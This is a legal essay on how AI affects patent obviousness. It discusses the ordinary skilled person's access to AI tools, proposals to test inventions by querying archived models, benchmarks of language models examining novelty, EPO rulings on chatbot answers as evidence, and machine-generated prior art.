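Praise for an invention helped AliveCor at the International Trade Commission. AI has less effect on the value of such evidence, as long as the praise comes from people who know the current tools. An engineer who uses AI every day and is still impressed by a device is a better witness than one who has never used AI. If the engineer who uses AI were not surprised by the device, that would help the party challenging the patent.

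### Unexpected properties

Suppose additive X, which the model ranked twelfth, makes the battery last longer, as the chemist hoped. The applicant then discovers that X also keeps the electrolyte from catching fire. Nothing in the model's output or the literature indicated this.

The applicant could compare X to the unexpectedly good battery in *Adams*. A challenger would prefer *Kubin*, where a newly discovered property did not save the claims. The two cases are compatible because the literature advised against the combination in *Adams* but pointed to the gene in *Kubin*. If ordinary testing for battery life would have led chemists to X, they would have got the fire resistance without looking for it, and *Kubin* is the better comparison. The new property would help the applicant most in a borderline case, such as one that depends on an 8% chance.

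The applicant would have a stronger case with a narrower claim to using X as a fire retardant in batteries that need one. Someone might have tried X to make a battery last longer, but nobody had a reason to try it for fire protection.

AI will probably make such surprises rarer, because a property is unexpected only if the skilled person's tools would not have predicted it. Drug design models already predict several properties of a molecule at once. Ni recommends that applicants rely for now on unexpected improvements in other properties and on newly discovered drug targets, but warns that both depend on what AI cannot yet do. A later model that predicts fire resistance should not affect the patent on X, because obviousness is judged as of the filing date. It would make it harder for the next company that finds a fire-resistant additive to argue that the result was unexpected.

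## Which AI tools count as ordinary?

The battery example assumed that an ordinary chemist had the model. In a real dispute, the examiner who cites the tool to reject a claim, or the company that challenges a granted patent, has to prove it. In an American district court, that company needs clear and convincing evidence of obviousness, so a general impression that everyone now uses AI will not be enough.

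Courts have not said exactly what the evidence must show. The nearest guide is *Kubin*, which relied on techniques that were well known and reliable. By analogy, a challenger should have to show that by the filing date people in the field knew about the tool, could get it and commonly used it for this kind of task. IPWatchdog's *AI and the Level of Ordinary Skill* takes a similar view, suggesting product documentation, papers on standard methods and industry surveys as evidence and excluding capabilities that only elite institutions have. The article also claims that AI has already made some once-exceptional drug research routine, but it gives no adoption figures, so an applicant who followed its advice could challenge that claim.

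Whether an AI tool counts as ordinary can depend on when the patent application was filed. AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, appeared in May 2024. An examiner judging an application filed that March could not assume that a skilled chemist had it, although earlier versions of AlphaFold already predicted the shapes of proteins. This problem arises more often with chatbots because companies keep replacing the model behind a familiar name, so evidence about "ChatGPT" is of little use unless it specifies the version.

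### From a chatbot to a private model

It is easiest to prove that a general chatbot was known and available, since anyone can open an account. Proving what chemists commonly use it for is harder. Evidence that they ask it to summarise papers or write code doesn't show that they ask it to design molecules, or that its designs are any good. That evidence may be enough to support an argument that the skilled person would have found and understood a document from another field, but it is much weaker support for a reasonable expectation that a particular compound would work.

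A public protein-structure model is probably the best candidate for an ordinary tool in drug research. The work on AlphaFold was published in a leading journal and earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so a challenger could easily show that chemists knew of it. Its task is also well defined, and laboratories can check its predictions against measured structures. But if a licence allows only academic research, a model that every university uses may be unavailable to the company chemists who do most of the work in a field. A protein's shape also shows only where a drug might attach, not which drug to make.

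An expensive specialist system, such as a molecule-design platform that costs several million dollars a year, is harder to classify. Customers and readers of its advertising would know about it, but it would be ordinary only if enough laboratories in the field subscribed to it or routinely hired someone who did.

A company's private model can't meet this test, because outsiders can't use it and may not know it exists. Yet that model may have produced the molecule in the patent application.

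### How AI proposes and filters molecules

Discovering a conventional drug often starts with a target, usually a protein that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists then look for a small molecule that binds to the target and changes what it does. AI can help at each step, as the Duke law professor Arti Rai explains in *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges*. For example, researchers have identified new genes associated with Alzheimer's by using machine learning on data linking genes to disease.

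Predictive models are trained on data from molecules that laboratories have already tested. Given a new structure, they estimate properties such as how tightly the molecule will bind to the target or how toxic it will be. A chemist can run a model on a library of compounds and send only the most promising to the laboratory.

Generative models propose structures that may not be in any library. One kind trains two networks against each other. The first produces imitations of known molecules and the second classifies molecules as real or imitation, until the imitations become hard to detect. A plausible molecule isn't necessarily useful, so predictive models then score the proposals on several properties at once. These properties often conflict, so the software returns a set of compromises, none of which could improve on one property without getting worse on another. Chemists make and test a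 few of these molecules, and they can use the results to train the models further.

Rai cites an industry estimate that most large drug companies work with about 10 million compounds, while the number of possible drug-like molecules is between 10<sup>33</sup> and 10<sup>60</sup>. Rai doubts that searching more molecules is valuable in itself. No laboratory can test more than a tiny fraction of them, so a great deal depends on how well the model predicts which ones are worth testing.

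An AI model's recommendations depend on its training. Ni explains that developers first choose the network's structure, the learning method and settings such as how quickly the model learns. During training, the model adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to fit the data. Two companies could start with the same published design and end up with models that recommend different molecules, because they trained them on different results. Small changes to the settings, or a little extra training on new data, can also have large effects. In one experiment Ni cites, different ways of retraining a model could switch its focus from one target to another.

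In a 2019 study, scientists at the drug company AbbVie trained a model on carefully checked private safety data for more than a million compounds. They tested it on 857 molecules with substantial clinical records, of which 456 had failed in trials and 401 had won approval. The model correctly predicted over 70% of the known off-target effects, meaning effects on proteins other than the intended one. A chemist elsewhere could read the paper but could not rebuild the model without similar data.

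Records of failure are particularly valuable because a model trained only on successful drugs has little basis for recognising a bad one. The large companies that run clinical trials hold most of these records, and even AbbVie could learn only from its own.

### Why the skilled person may be weaker than the applicant

The law does not count the files in AbbVie's private database as prior art. Ni points out that a document isn't publicly accessible if people reasonably expected it to stay confidential. The skilled person is therefore presumed to know every relevant published paper but none of those files.

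Suppose the battery company's private model had ranked additive X third, while the best public model ranked it 2,900th. The company's chemists would have tried X in their first week. A skilled person with the public model would have had no reason to try it, so X would look surprising and the company might get its patent. Ni calls this surprise "an artifact of the asymmetry" between the two sets of tools, and argues that it lets companies patent products that were not hard for them to find. The standard then becomes too easy to meet, as Abbott feared it would if courts ignored AI.

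The argument is strongest when many companies have private models of similar quality. If five rivals would each have reached X within a year using their own data, the public gains little from granting one of them a patent. If only one company had the data, its patent is easier to justify, because nobody else was about to find X, the company may have spent years collecting the results that pointed to it, and the patent discloses X to everyone else. Ni does not clearly distinguish these situations. Evidence of simultaneous invention could help a court tell them apart, but rivals who work in secret leave little of it unless they file applications or publish.

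Rai sees the same gap as a reason not to worry too much about AI and obviousness. Sophisticated research nearly always involves some data and skills that belong to the applicant. As long as the applicant files before using them to market a product, nobody can cite them against the patent. She expects this protection to last until general-purpose models can give scientifically reliable answers to general questions. She worries that companies will patent ideas they have hardly tested, which is a separate problem from obviousness.

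A court might try to close the gap by treating the private model as a matter of skill instead of prior art. The *GPAC* factors describe how people in a field work, so a court could find that ordinary drug chemists train models on their employers' results. It would then have to decide what such a model would have recommended. That would take actual data, and the available data would probably be the patent owner's.

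The skilled person may also be able to modify public models. Ni argues that ordinary creativity, as the Federal Circuit applied it in *AliveCor*, could include adjusting a known algorithm or applying it to different data. Drug models are so sensitive to such changes that the adjusted model might be much better or much worse than the original. A challenger's expert would be tempted to present the version that happens to find the patented molecule, so the court would need evidence that chemists ordinarily made that adjustment.

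Better public tools would narrow the gap more reliably. The US Food and Drug Administration is developing SafetAI, a set of models that predict whether a compound will cause cancer, damage DNA or harm the liver, kidneys or heart. Rai expects that even small firms could use them. Once they did so routinely, a chemist's expectation that a molecule would pass these safety checks would depend less on private data.

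Early evidence also suggests that AI does not usually help chemists produce chemistry far from what is already known. In preliminary results, Rai and a co-author found that the average AI-generated drug was no more structurally novel than comparison drugs. This supports Ni's suspicion that many of these products are routine, but only indirectly, because a molecule can closely resemble an old one and still behave unexpectedly.

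### Should scarce tools raise the standard?

John Villasenor (2024), in *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards*, argued against tying the skilled person to the latest technology. He was writing about AI that searches the prior art, not AI that designs drugs. The law already presumes that the skilled person knows all the prior art, so in his view a better search tool brings real inventors closer to that imaginary figure without making the figure more capable. He added that the most advanced tools may at first be expensive and available to only a few people, so a standard based on them would judge most inventors against tools they do not have.

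Ni considers how this argument applies to drug design and rejects it. The most useful data and models in drug research are secret, he argues, so searching every published document won't bring the skilled person level with a real company's chemists. Citing *Kubin* and the Norvasc decision, he also argues that limited adoption is no reason to exclude AI from the analysis altogether.

These replies don't fully answer Villasenor. He objected to a standard based on tools that few people have, and his argument allows a tool to count once it is widely used. The Norvasc court was discussing experiments that any competent chemist could carry out, given the money. It did not hold that equipment found in only a few laboratories was ordinary. Ni is right, however, that price alone should not exclude a tool. Laboratories regularly buy instruments that no individual could afford, or pay outside firms to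 run samples on them. An expensive model should therefore count if most drug companies use it.

Ni also argues on policy grounds that if the skilled person is assumed to have no AI, companies can use it to explore the molecules closest to a drug they have already patented and patent minor variations, which may delay cheaper generics. He is especially concerned about continuation patents, which let an owner add new claims based on an earlier application while keeping its filing date. But raising the level of skill would do little about continuations of old applications. A continuation of a 2015 application is judged by what was obvious in 2015, so a tool that became ordinary in 2026 is irrelevant. The main protection against abuse of continuations is the rule that the original description must support the new claims. A higher standard would be more useful against new applications for minor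 variations.

### How widely do drug researchers use AI?

Whether specialist drug models are still scarce is a question of fact that the available counts only partly settle. Rai cites a 2024 review that searched a commercial database of drugs in development for AI-related terms and found 164 experimental drugs and one approved product. About three quarters of the uses involved finding or designing the molecule, and 22% involved identifying the target. Another review from the same year found 67 ongoing trials in which AI-focused companies had used AI before testing in people. Ni cites a market report that counts more than 900 partnerships between 91 large drug companies and AI drug discovery firms.

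None of these figures gives the share of medicinal chemists who used a particular kind of model for a particular task. The partnerships could help a patent owner, who might argue that large companies hired specialists because their own chemists could not do the work. A challenger would answer that hiring specialists had become ordinary practice. The term "AI" also covers very different activities. The approved product in the 2024 review was a stem cell therapy, and its developers had used a statistical method to estimate whether a trial would succeed, a task unrelated to designing a molecule.

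A survey would be better evidence if it covered practitioners in the relevant field and the specific tasks they use AI for. A finding that most scientists use AI might mostly reflect chatbots that help them write. For a dispute over a drug patent filed in 2026, it would be useful to know how many chemists working on similar drugs used models to choose or design compounds that year, which models they used and how often they followed the recommendations. AI use could also differ a great deal between fields. IPWatchdog's other example is circuit design, where AI now comes as part of the design software. In such a field, a challenger might prove common use from sales of the standard package.

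The drug industry's descriptions of AI drug discovery are already dated. PhRMA called it recent and highly experimental in 2024, and Ni quotes another commentator, Matthew Chun, who thought it was far from making the field predictable. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. Phase 3 is the last stage before approval. The trial weakens the claim that the technology is merely experimental, but it doesn't show that chemists at other companies could have found the same drug, since Insilico used its own platforms.

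### Should applicants have to disclose their use of AI?

Kenny Truong proposed in 2024 that patent applicants should have to disclose how they used AI. According to Ni, Truong argued that the disclosures would show the state of AI technology in each field, and that the USPTO could demand them under an existing rule. The rule lets an examiner require information reasonably necessary to decide whether an invention is patentable. *Rethinking the Obviousness Inquiry in the Age of Generative AI*, a law journal note, also discusses the need for a separate disclosure requirement.

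The office has shown little interest in asking applicants about their use of AI. When Vidal ruled out a new disclosure requirement in May 2024, she said that existing rules called for disclosure of AI use only "in rare circumstances". She reasoned that AI's part in an invention will become harder to identify as AI becomes ubiquitous and people build on each other's AI-assisted inventions. That is a fair objection to tracing every contribution to one invention, but it is less persuasive against a short question about which kinds of model the applicant used, which is all an examiner would need to learn what tools are used in a field. The office's 2025 inventorship guidance gives examiners even less reason to ask, because they now presume that the named inventors are correct, according to Mondaq's *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance With New Guidance*.

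Ni's main objection is confidentiality. Any details of a model that the patent office considered important to its decision would become public when it granted the patent. The applicant may not be free to reveal them, since drug companies often use a partner's models under contracts that forbid disclosure. Ni also doubts that examiners could work out the ordinary level of skill from these details. Disclosing only broad categories of tool would expose fewer secrets, but it would also reveal less about what the tools could do.

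Rai reports that when the USPTO consulted on inventorship, companies built around AI objected on legal grounds to a duty to describe how an invention was made. They cited the sentence in section 103 that forbids refusing a patent because of how someone made the invention. Strictly, such a duty would not breach that rule, because describing a process is not a ground for refusal. The companies' practical fear is more reasonable, since an examiner who reads that a model produced a molecule in an afternoon may find it hard not to think the molecule obvious. Other critics complained that researchers refine their prompts many times and that recording every step would waste time.

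Applicants disclose very little about their use of AI when they aren't required to. Rai and her team started with 508 firms that an investment database listed under AI drug discovery. They narrowed these to 28 that had at least three patents and whose marketing suggested that they relied exclusively on AI to find treatments, then added 12 firms from an earlier review. They excluded software patents and read those on the firms' biological products, mainly molecules and ways of using them. Of 135 such patents as of December 2023, only four mentioned AI anywhere.

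This doesn't prove that AI produced the other 131 inventions. Marketing may exaggerate a company's use of AI, as Rai acknowledges, and even a company built around AI may find some molecules by older methods. Drug patents also typically disclose little about how the inventors worked. In the 50 conventional patents Rai checked, the inventors usually disclosed only the earlier molecules they had altered. That was still more than the AI companies disclosed, and readers already understand the strengths and limits of the conventional methods.

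In the same research, patents on small molecules from AI companies discussed animal testing significantly less often than those from conventional firms. Rai and Janet Freilich developed this into a study in *Science* of patents from more than 100 AI drug companies, and warned that the companies were patenting too early. IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025) replied that the study misunderstood how drug patents work. Drug companies commonly file before they have much test data, so early filing alone is weak evidence of an AI problem. Freilich and Rai's *Patents on AI-Derived Drugs* (2026) reported that these patents show evidence of scientific progress but also raise new legal challenges.

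Insilico's drug shows that a disclosure of AI use can be short. The drug's patent does not explain how AI found the molecule, but a scientific article the company published later describes the process in about two pages. The article explains how one AI platform identified the target and another designed molecules to act on it, and it summarizes the training data and checks. Rai thinks a description of that length would be enough for a patent.

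Outsiders otherwise have to infer how a company worked from advertising, journal articles and patents on the software. *AI Is Inventing Molecules* (2026), a law review article about inventorship, acknowledges having "neither a complete set of facts nor the human researchers' testimonies". A challenger in court can demand documents and question the inventors, but that happens years after the patent office decides. The resulting evidence also mainly shows how one company worked. To prove that the company's tools were ordinary, the challenger still needs evidence from its competitors, who have their own reasons to keep their models secret.

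## Could an AI model be used to test for obviousness?

Once a challenger has shown that ordinary chemists had a particular model, running it is the most direct way to learn what they could have done with it. An examiner could give the model the inventor's problem and see whether it produces the invention, or could show it the claim and the prior art and ask whether the claim is obvious. Legal scholars have mostly proposed the first method, while computer scientists have mostly tested the second.

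### Abbott's reproducibility test

According to *Ryan Abbott on Machines as IP* (2017), a blog post about an early draft of Abbott's article, the usual *Graham* inquiry would be nearly impossible to apply to a machine. Abbott instead proposed checking whether a standard machine could produce the invention independently. An examiner or court would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Establish whether people in the field normally use inventive machines. Applicants would have to disclose when a machine helped conceive their inventions, and the patent office would combine these disclosures.
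2. Choose one or more machines to represent the average worker.
3. Give those machines the prior art and other public data, and a limited time to work on the problem.
4. Treat the invention as obvious if the machines can reproduce it with sufficient ease.

The time limit matters because a program that generates partly random designs might eventually produce almost anything. For example, Abbott would give IBM's Watson system a day to produce a new catalyst for refining petroleum.

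To show how hard it is to choose which machine should set the standard, Abbott imagines that DeepMind's system has 35% of the market for catalyst research and Watson has 20%. If DeepMind's system alone set the standard, its users would find it harder to get patents than users of rival systems, because the machine that made their inventions would also be the test. Abbott would therefore include several machines and refuse a patent only if the invention was obvious by the standard of every one. He recognises that one poor machine could then lower the standard for everyone. Requiring a minimum market share would exclude some poor machines, but a cheap, weak model may also be popular.

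In 2019, Abbott thought asking experts what the machines could do was more practical than querying the machines. That is no longer true of general chatbots, because an examiner can query one in seconds and an expert might struggle to predict its answer.

### Keeping old models for examiners

Haque, Rose and DeSetto (2024), in *The Non-Obvious Razor & Generative AI*, propose that the USPTO keep a series of AI models labelled by month, year or even day. It could build approximations of commercial models, store old versions of the originals, or ask Congress to make developers store them. Because examiners usually take up an application two or three years after filing, they would ask the model from the filing date simple questions, as a curious engineer might. The answers would help to establish what an ordinary practitioner could have got from AI at the time. They could also help the applicant,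 for instance if models from that time advised against the solution.

This proposal treats the model as one of the skilled person's tools, whereas Abbott would eventually replace the person with the machine. The proposal also allows for AI being more useful in some fields, such as programming, than in others, such as chemistry.

Haque and colleagues go too far when they conclude that an invention should be nonobvious "by definition" if the examiner cannot easily replicate it with AI available at the time. The pedal in *KSR* was obvious to an engineer without AI, so a weak model's failure to suggest it would not have shown that it was nonobvious. The examiner might also fail because of poor prompts. A model's success can be evidence against a patent, but its failure should count for little unless the model usually does well on similar problems.

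### Training data and dates

Examiners would need a model trained before the filing date, because a current one may have learned about the invention from later documents. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its earliest filing date, often before an examiner reads it. Telling a current model to ignore everything after a certain date is unreliable, because nobody can check which training documents influenced its answer.

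*Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, by four German patent attorneys including Gierse and Buchheim, points out that anyone can download an open model and run it years later. The repository Hugging Face offers more than two million such models. The paper's example is Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 and which examiners could use for applications filed after that.

An old model's training data can also omit relevant prior art. Suppose a company filed an application on 1 June 2025, when the best available model had training data ending on 31 October 2024. The model would lack the last seven months of prior art, although the law presumes that the skilled person knows all of it. The examiner could paste in the missing documents, but picking two relevant papers out of thousands would give the model a hint.

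Engineers also use models that search the web. If the examiner connected an old model to today's internet, it might retrieve the published application, but leaving it offline would make it a weaker tool than engineers had. A fair test therefore needs an archive of the literature searchable at the time, as well as the model. Closed commercial models are harder to preserve because outsiders cannot store copies and, as Haque and colleagues note, developers often do not maintain earlier versions.

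### What the prompt gives away

In the pedal case, an examiner could ask a model how to adapt Asano's pedal to an electronic throttle without wearing out the wires. Or the examiner could ask where on the pedal's support to mount the sensor, which would give away much of the answer.

European examiners already have to state the technical problem without pointing to the solution, so their wording would make a reasonable prompt. But they choose that problem after reading the application. Gierse and colleagues object that the old model would be "asked to solve a problem that was not posed at the time", which could make it look more capable than it was. The objection is fair, but it applies almost equally to the existing European method. A prompt would at least give the applicant a written record to dispute.

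A patent office could reduce the risk by having someone who has not read the claims write the prompts. This would not help when the inventor's achievement was identifying the problem, as with the leaking vial, because any prompt that named the cause would contain the discovery.

Haque and colleagues accept that finding the right prompt can take creativity. They suggest that examiners consider whether the prompt uses jargon inventively, whether other wordings give the same result and whether similar wordings fail. This check is useful because an engineer would probably have reached the claimed solution if twenty plainly worded prompts all lead to it. If only one peculiar prompt does, its writer may have supplied the insight.

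### How many times should the examiner ask?

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different solutions. Suppose each run has a 0.2% chance of giving the claimed solution. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.998<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 2% for ten runs and about 86% for a thousand.

| Chance that one run gives the claimed solution | At least once in 10 runs | At least once in 100 runs | At least once in 1,000 runs |
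|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

An examiner who stops at ten runs would probably grant the patent in the top row, but a challenger who pays for a thousand would probably defeat it. Neither the statute nor the case law sets the number of runs. Abbott's one-day limit doesn't set it either, because the number still depends on how long each run takes. A day allows 24 one-hour runs, with about a 5% chance of success, or 1,440 one-minute runs, with about a 94% chance.

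His rule about using several machines also has a large effect. If two models each have a 0.2% chance of producing the solution in a single run, and the examiner runs each a thousand times, there is a 98% chance that at least one produces it but only a 75% chance that both do.

The result also depends on the model's settings, such as temperature, which controls how far the output can depart from the most likely one. At a temperature of zero, the model should give the same answer every time, so a solution that would otherwise appear once in 500 runs would almost certainly never appear, however often the examiner asked.

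Gierse and colleagues ask whether a single matching output is enough to show obviousness or whether the model must give the solution with some minimum probability. A minimum probability makes more sense, because it depends on how readily the tool leads to the invention, not on how many runs the challenger can pay for. The examiner could also limit the runs to the number that practitioners ordinarily make and have time to check.

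Low probabilities are hard to measure, though. If the model has a 0.2% chance of producing a solution in each run, a thousand runs will produce two matches on average, but about 14% of thousand-run tests will produce none and another 14% will produce four or more. Two honest experts could therefore report quite different results. A solution that appears in 20% of runs is much easier to measure, since a hundred runs would nearly always produce between 10 and 30 matches. Anyone who submits results should have to submit every run, because otherwise a challenger could run the model ten thousand times and show the court only the best answer.

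### Recognising the invention in the output

If two answers in a thousand runs match the claim, the examiner can pick them out because the examiner has read the claim. An engineer working before the filing date would have had a thousand proposals and perhaps no reason to prefer those two. This is the same difficulty as with additive X, and more computing power makes it worse, since each extra match comes with about 500 more wrong answers to check.

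It may also be unclear whether an output matches the claim. Suppose the claim covers a valve whose seal is made of a particular polymer and is between two and three millimetres thick, and the model's output is "a thicker seal made of a more resistant material". A challenger would say this is the same idea. The applicant would answer that the output specified neither the polymer nor the thickness, and that choosing them was the invention. The examiner would still have to decide whether those choices would have been obvious to an ordinary engineer.

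Gierse and colleagues note that language models produce convincing but false text, so even when a model's output perfectly matches the claimed invention, someone has to check whether it would teach a skilled person to make the invention.

People may disagree about whether a design matches a claim. *PatRe* (2026) tested models on writing examiners' letters and applicants' replies. Three doctoral students in intellectual property scored 200 of these texts without knowing which model had written them. Their scores for accuracy had a correlation of about 0.61, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly. Scoring these texts is a different task from matching a design to a claim, but it calls for similar judgement.

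### Language models as examiners

Asking a model for a verdict avoids having to find one good answer among hundreds. Most experiments on this concern novelty, which should be easier to judge than obviousness because it involves only one earlier document at a time.

Ikoma and Mitamura (2025), in *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?*, built a test from 3,975 computing patents with applications from 2014 and 2015. For each, they took either the original claim, which an examiner had rejected as not new, or the amended claim that the examiner later allowed. The model had to classify the claim as rejected or allowed, with or without the passages of prior art the examiner had cited. Half the claims were new, so guessing would score about 50%.

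OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 73% when it had only the claim. When it also had the prior art, its best score was 58%, and the highest score by any model was Llama 3's 62%. A model that was comparing the two texts should have done better with both. The models were probably picking up clues in the wording, since applicants usually add detail to get a claim allowed. In the original training data, allowed claims averaged 216 words and rejected ones 112, although the researchers corrected for length before training.

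The human baseline was one of the researchers, who got 13 out of 20 right from the claim alone and 12 out of 20 with the prior art. This sample is too small to show whether the models were better or worse than people, and it does not include a professional examiner.

Newer models seem to make more use of the prior art. In *Is It Novel and Why?* (2026), a smaller version of Qwen3 scored 61% with the prior art and 54% without it. The best language model, Qwen3.5, reached 71% with self-consistency, which usually means taking the most common of several answers. A much simpler program that used only the claim scored 75%, but this doesn't show that it could examine patents, because it got every answer wrong on an adversarial subset of the test. Qwen3.5 scored 68% on that subset.

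The same experiment shows that a verdict can depend heavily on procedure. Qwen3.5 classified 51% of claims as new when it examined them in a single step, and 30% when it followed a hierarchical procedure. An applicant could win or lose because of how the patent office had set up the software.

An examiner also has to find the prior art. *Novel or Not?* (2026) tested AI agents that search for documents and then write a decision. The best, Claude Opus 5, found fewer than half of the documents that human examiners had cited and kept fewer than a third in its final selection. Some of its other documents may have been as good, so these figures do not prove that it searched badly. But the paper also found that agents could reach the correct decision without finding the examiner's documents. This is a serious defect in an examiner, who must give reasons that the applicant can answer.

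A model's size is a poor guide to how well it searches for prior art. A specially trained model with 4 billion parameters found 39% of the cited documents, more than a version of Qwen3.5 about a hundred times larger. Chikkamath (2026) warns in *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models* that reported gains in patent searching often come from how researchers build the test, not from better searching. A patent office should therefore try any model on its own past cases before relying on a published score.

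Knowing patent law is a separate skill. *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (Khera, Alamian and colleagues, 2025) tested models on true-or-false legal questions from the preliminary exam for European patent attorneys. The best model, OpenAI's o1, got 82% right, below the 90% that the researchers took as the professional standard. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. A finding that may outlast the scores is that the patent professionals who reviewed the answers valued clear writing and legal reasoning more than correctness. A fluent model could therefore persuade an examiner of a mistake.

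Whoever writes the model's instructions can also change the legal standard it applies. *The Patent Lottery* (2026) simulated examiners by giving a language model a number for how readily it should combine earlier documents. Below 0.4, the model was to accept common sense or a design choice as a reason to combine them. Above 0.6, it was to require an explicit teaching or suggestion in the prior art, which resembles the strict approach that the Supreme Court rejected in *KSR*. A separate strictness setting added the instruction that rejection serves the public interest when the evidence is ambiguous. The statute contains no number that a patent office could use to decide which settings are lawful.

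### The AI tools examiners already use

Patent offices currently use AI mainly to find and sort documents. *Will the “Human in the Loop” please stand up?* (Best, 2026) describes the tools that the European Patent Office (EPO) presented at a conference early that year. Software groups potentially relevant prior art before an examiner reads the application. AI also suggests the technical classification, which determines which examiners get the case. Examiners can then search further with ANSERA, an internal system whose sources include more than 5.5 million documents from standards bodies. The EPO is also introducing AI-assisted minutes of hearings, and it offers a chatbot that answers questions about European patent law and cites its sources.

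None of these tools decides whether an invention is obvious. The EPO's slogan is that AI assists and humans decide, and one of its directors said the bar for patentability has not changed. Better searching can still lead to more refusals, because an examiner may find a document that would previously have gone unnoticed. The first list of documents could also influence which one the examiner picks as the closest prior art, and therefore how they state the problem. By Villasenor's argument, though, better searching enforces the existing standard without raising it.

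### Chatbot answers as evidence in Europe

The EPO's appeal boards have been unreceptive to parties who offer chatbot answers as evidence. *T 1193/23* (2025) concerned a patent on a way of safely starting or stopping a rotor in a yarn-spinning machine by checking the control system of the rotor's magnetic bearing, or the data connection to its motor. An earlier patent described monitoring the air gap in the bearing and switching off the drive if the gap went outside its limits. The owner of the later patent argued that "checking" meant a single check, not continuous monitoring, and said that ChatGPT's answers supported this reading.

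The owner read the chatbot's answers aloud at the hearing but never filed them, so the board could not consider their exact content. The board added that the answers were irrelevant, because the meaning of a claim depends on how the skilled person understands it. It said the spread of chatbots did not justify assuming that an answer necessarily reflects that understanding at the relevant date. The user does not know what data the developer trained the model on, and the answer can depend heavily on the context and wording of the question. The board said that technical literature could have proved the meaning, but the owner had filed none. It found that the claim was not new, and IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person* (2025) reports that the board revoked the patent. That title slightly overstates the ruling, because the board held only that nobody can assume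 an answer is representative.

GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO*, which discusses this case and T 206/22, reports two further objections. Unlike the skilled person, a chatbot is not a specialist in a well-defined field, and it may draw on documents from after the relevant date.

In *T 0535/21* (2024), an EPO Board of Appeal considered whether an electrical converter involved an inventive step. The applicant argued that the converter was safer because it used a microcontroller, a small computer on one chip, instead of a microprocessor. The applicant submitted an answer from Microsoft Copilot that described microprocessors as more complex and so potentially more prone to security problems. The board accepted that this might be true but held that the answer was not suitable evidence. The extract included a warning that AI-generated content could be wrong, and someone would have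 to confirm the statements from independent sources and check whether the sources Copilot had listed existed. The board did not pursue this, because the applicant would have lost even if Copilot was right. Microcontrollers were common in electrical devices, and the applicant had not explained exactly how one made the converter safer.

In these cases the parties used chatbots as a dictionary or reference book. They did not give an old model the inventor's problem to show what an engineer could have done with the model's help, so the boards have not ruled on that kind of test. Gierse and colleagues think an archived model would at least overcome the objection about dates. It would not fully answer the objection about unknown training data, because developers often release a model without its training data.

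They also set out an argument for excluding such tests altogether, which is that a solution a model could have generated but never did is not prior art, just as an article someone could have written but never published is not. The argument is right about prior art, but it does not settle what the skilled person could do. In American law, even an unpublished result can be obvious, as *Kubin* shows.

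A middle course would be to treat a model's output like an expert's report. The party relying on it would need evidence, such as textbooks, industry standards or expert testimony, that the skilled person would have used the model, not merely that it was available. The EPO would also have to decide whether to run the model itself, leave that to the parties or appoint an independent expert. According to Gierse and colleagues, the prevailing view in autumn 2025 was still that the skilled person in EPO proceedings does not routinely use generative AI.

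## Can AI-generated text block later patents?

AI could also block patents by enlarging the prior art that the skilled person is presumed to know, even if it doesn't make that person more capable. If a computer publishes a description of a valve in March and an engineer invents the same valve in June, an examiner might reject the engineer's application even though nobody had read the description.

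Yordy (2021), in *The Library of Babel for Prior Art*, explains the effect with a model by Scott Baker and Claudio Mezzetti. Public knowledge is *p*, the inventor's knowledge is *i*, and the inventor gets a patent only if *i* is at least *p* + Δ, where Δ is the step the law requires beyond what is known. More capable researchers, the subject of Abbott's argument, make Δ larger, while machine-generated text makes *p* larger. Yordy expects millions of such texts to raise *p* considerably, even if each adds only a trivial amount. The model doesn't show, however, that a text nobody has understood may add to what the law treats as known without adding to what anyone actually knows.

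### Publishing inventions in bulk

Companies have long published technical details to stop rivals from patenting them. A service called Research Disclosure has done this for clients since 1960, and IBM was notorious for it, according to *Patents in an Era of Infinite Monkeys and Artificial Intelligence* (Hattenbach and Glucoft, 2015). Granted patents have cited such publications more than 50,000 times, according to a count cited by Yordy. But people wrote those documents about ideas they had actually had.

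By 2015 a company called Cloem was offering software that turned one patent claim into tens of thousands of variations. The software replaced words with narrower terms, names of parts or opposites, so "vehicle" might become "truck" or "wheel". A customer could publish the results to stop competitors from patenting improvements.

Alexander Reben's project All Prior Art, online since 2016, recombines text from US patents and published applications. Reben wants to "democratize ideas" and frustrate patent trolls, companies that make money by licensing patents instead of using them. The project had generated 1.66 million "inventions" by 11 April 2016, according to Boing Boing's *A project to algorithmically generate all "prior art"* (2016). The total had passed 570 million by March 2022, when *Procedurally Generated Prior Art* (Schneider, 2022) examined the project's legal status. According to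 *Computer Generated Prior Art*, a blog post by the law firm Nutter, the project generates about 36,000 ideas a minute, a rate that would produce 570 million in eleven days.

Reben admits that most of the output is nonsense. One sample Schneider quotes starts with an electronic device whose battery is in its strap, then moves to a treatment for pests in soil.

A newer project, All the Patents, plans to use language models to group existing patent claims by meaning and then publish every possible combination. There are far more combinations than anyone could publish, since ten million claims would make about 50 trillion pairs, before counting larger combinations.

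Schneider found that, by 2022, no federal court opinion had cited All Prior Art or a companion project, All the Claims, as prior art, and no later case is known. No examiner is known to have relied on either project, although a rejection based on one could easily go unnoticed. A likely reason is that examiners tend to search narrow sources such as technical journals, as Daniel Nazer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suggested in NPR's *Can Silly Patents Help Fight Frivolous Lawsuits?* (2016).

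### Could anyone have found the text?

The US statute bars a patent on anything "described in a printed publication" or otherwise available to the public before the filing date. Schneider notes that the statute does not require a human author, although it does require a human inventor. Crouch (2024) wrote on the patent law blog Patently-O that he worries about the volume of senseless text, but not about AI authorship if the text advances the field. He estimated that AI systems had produced more text in two years than people had ever published.

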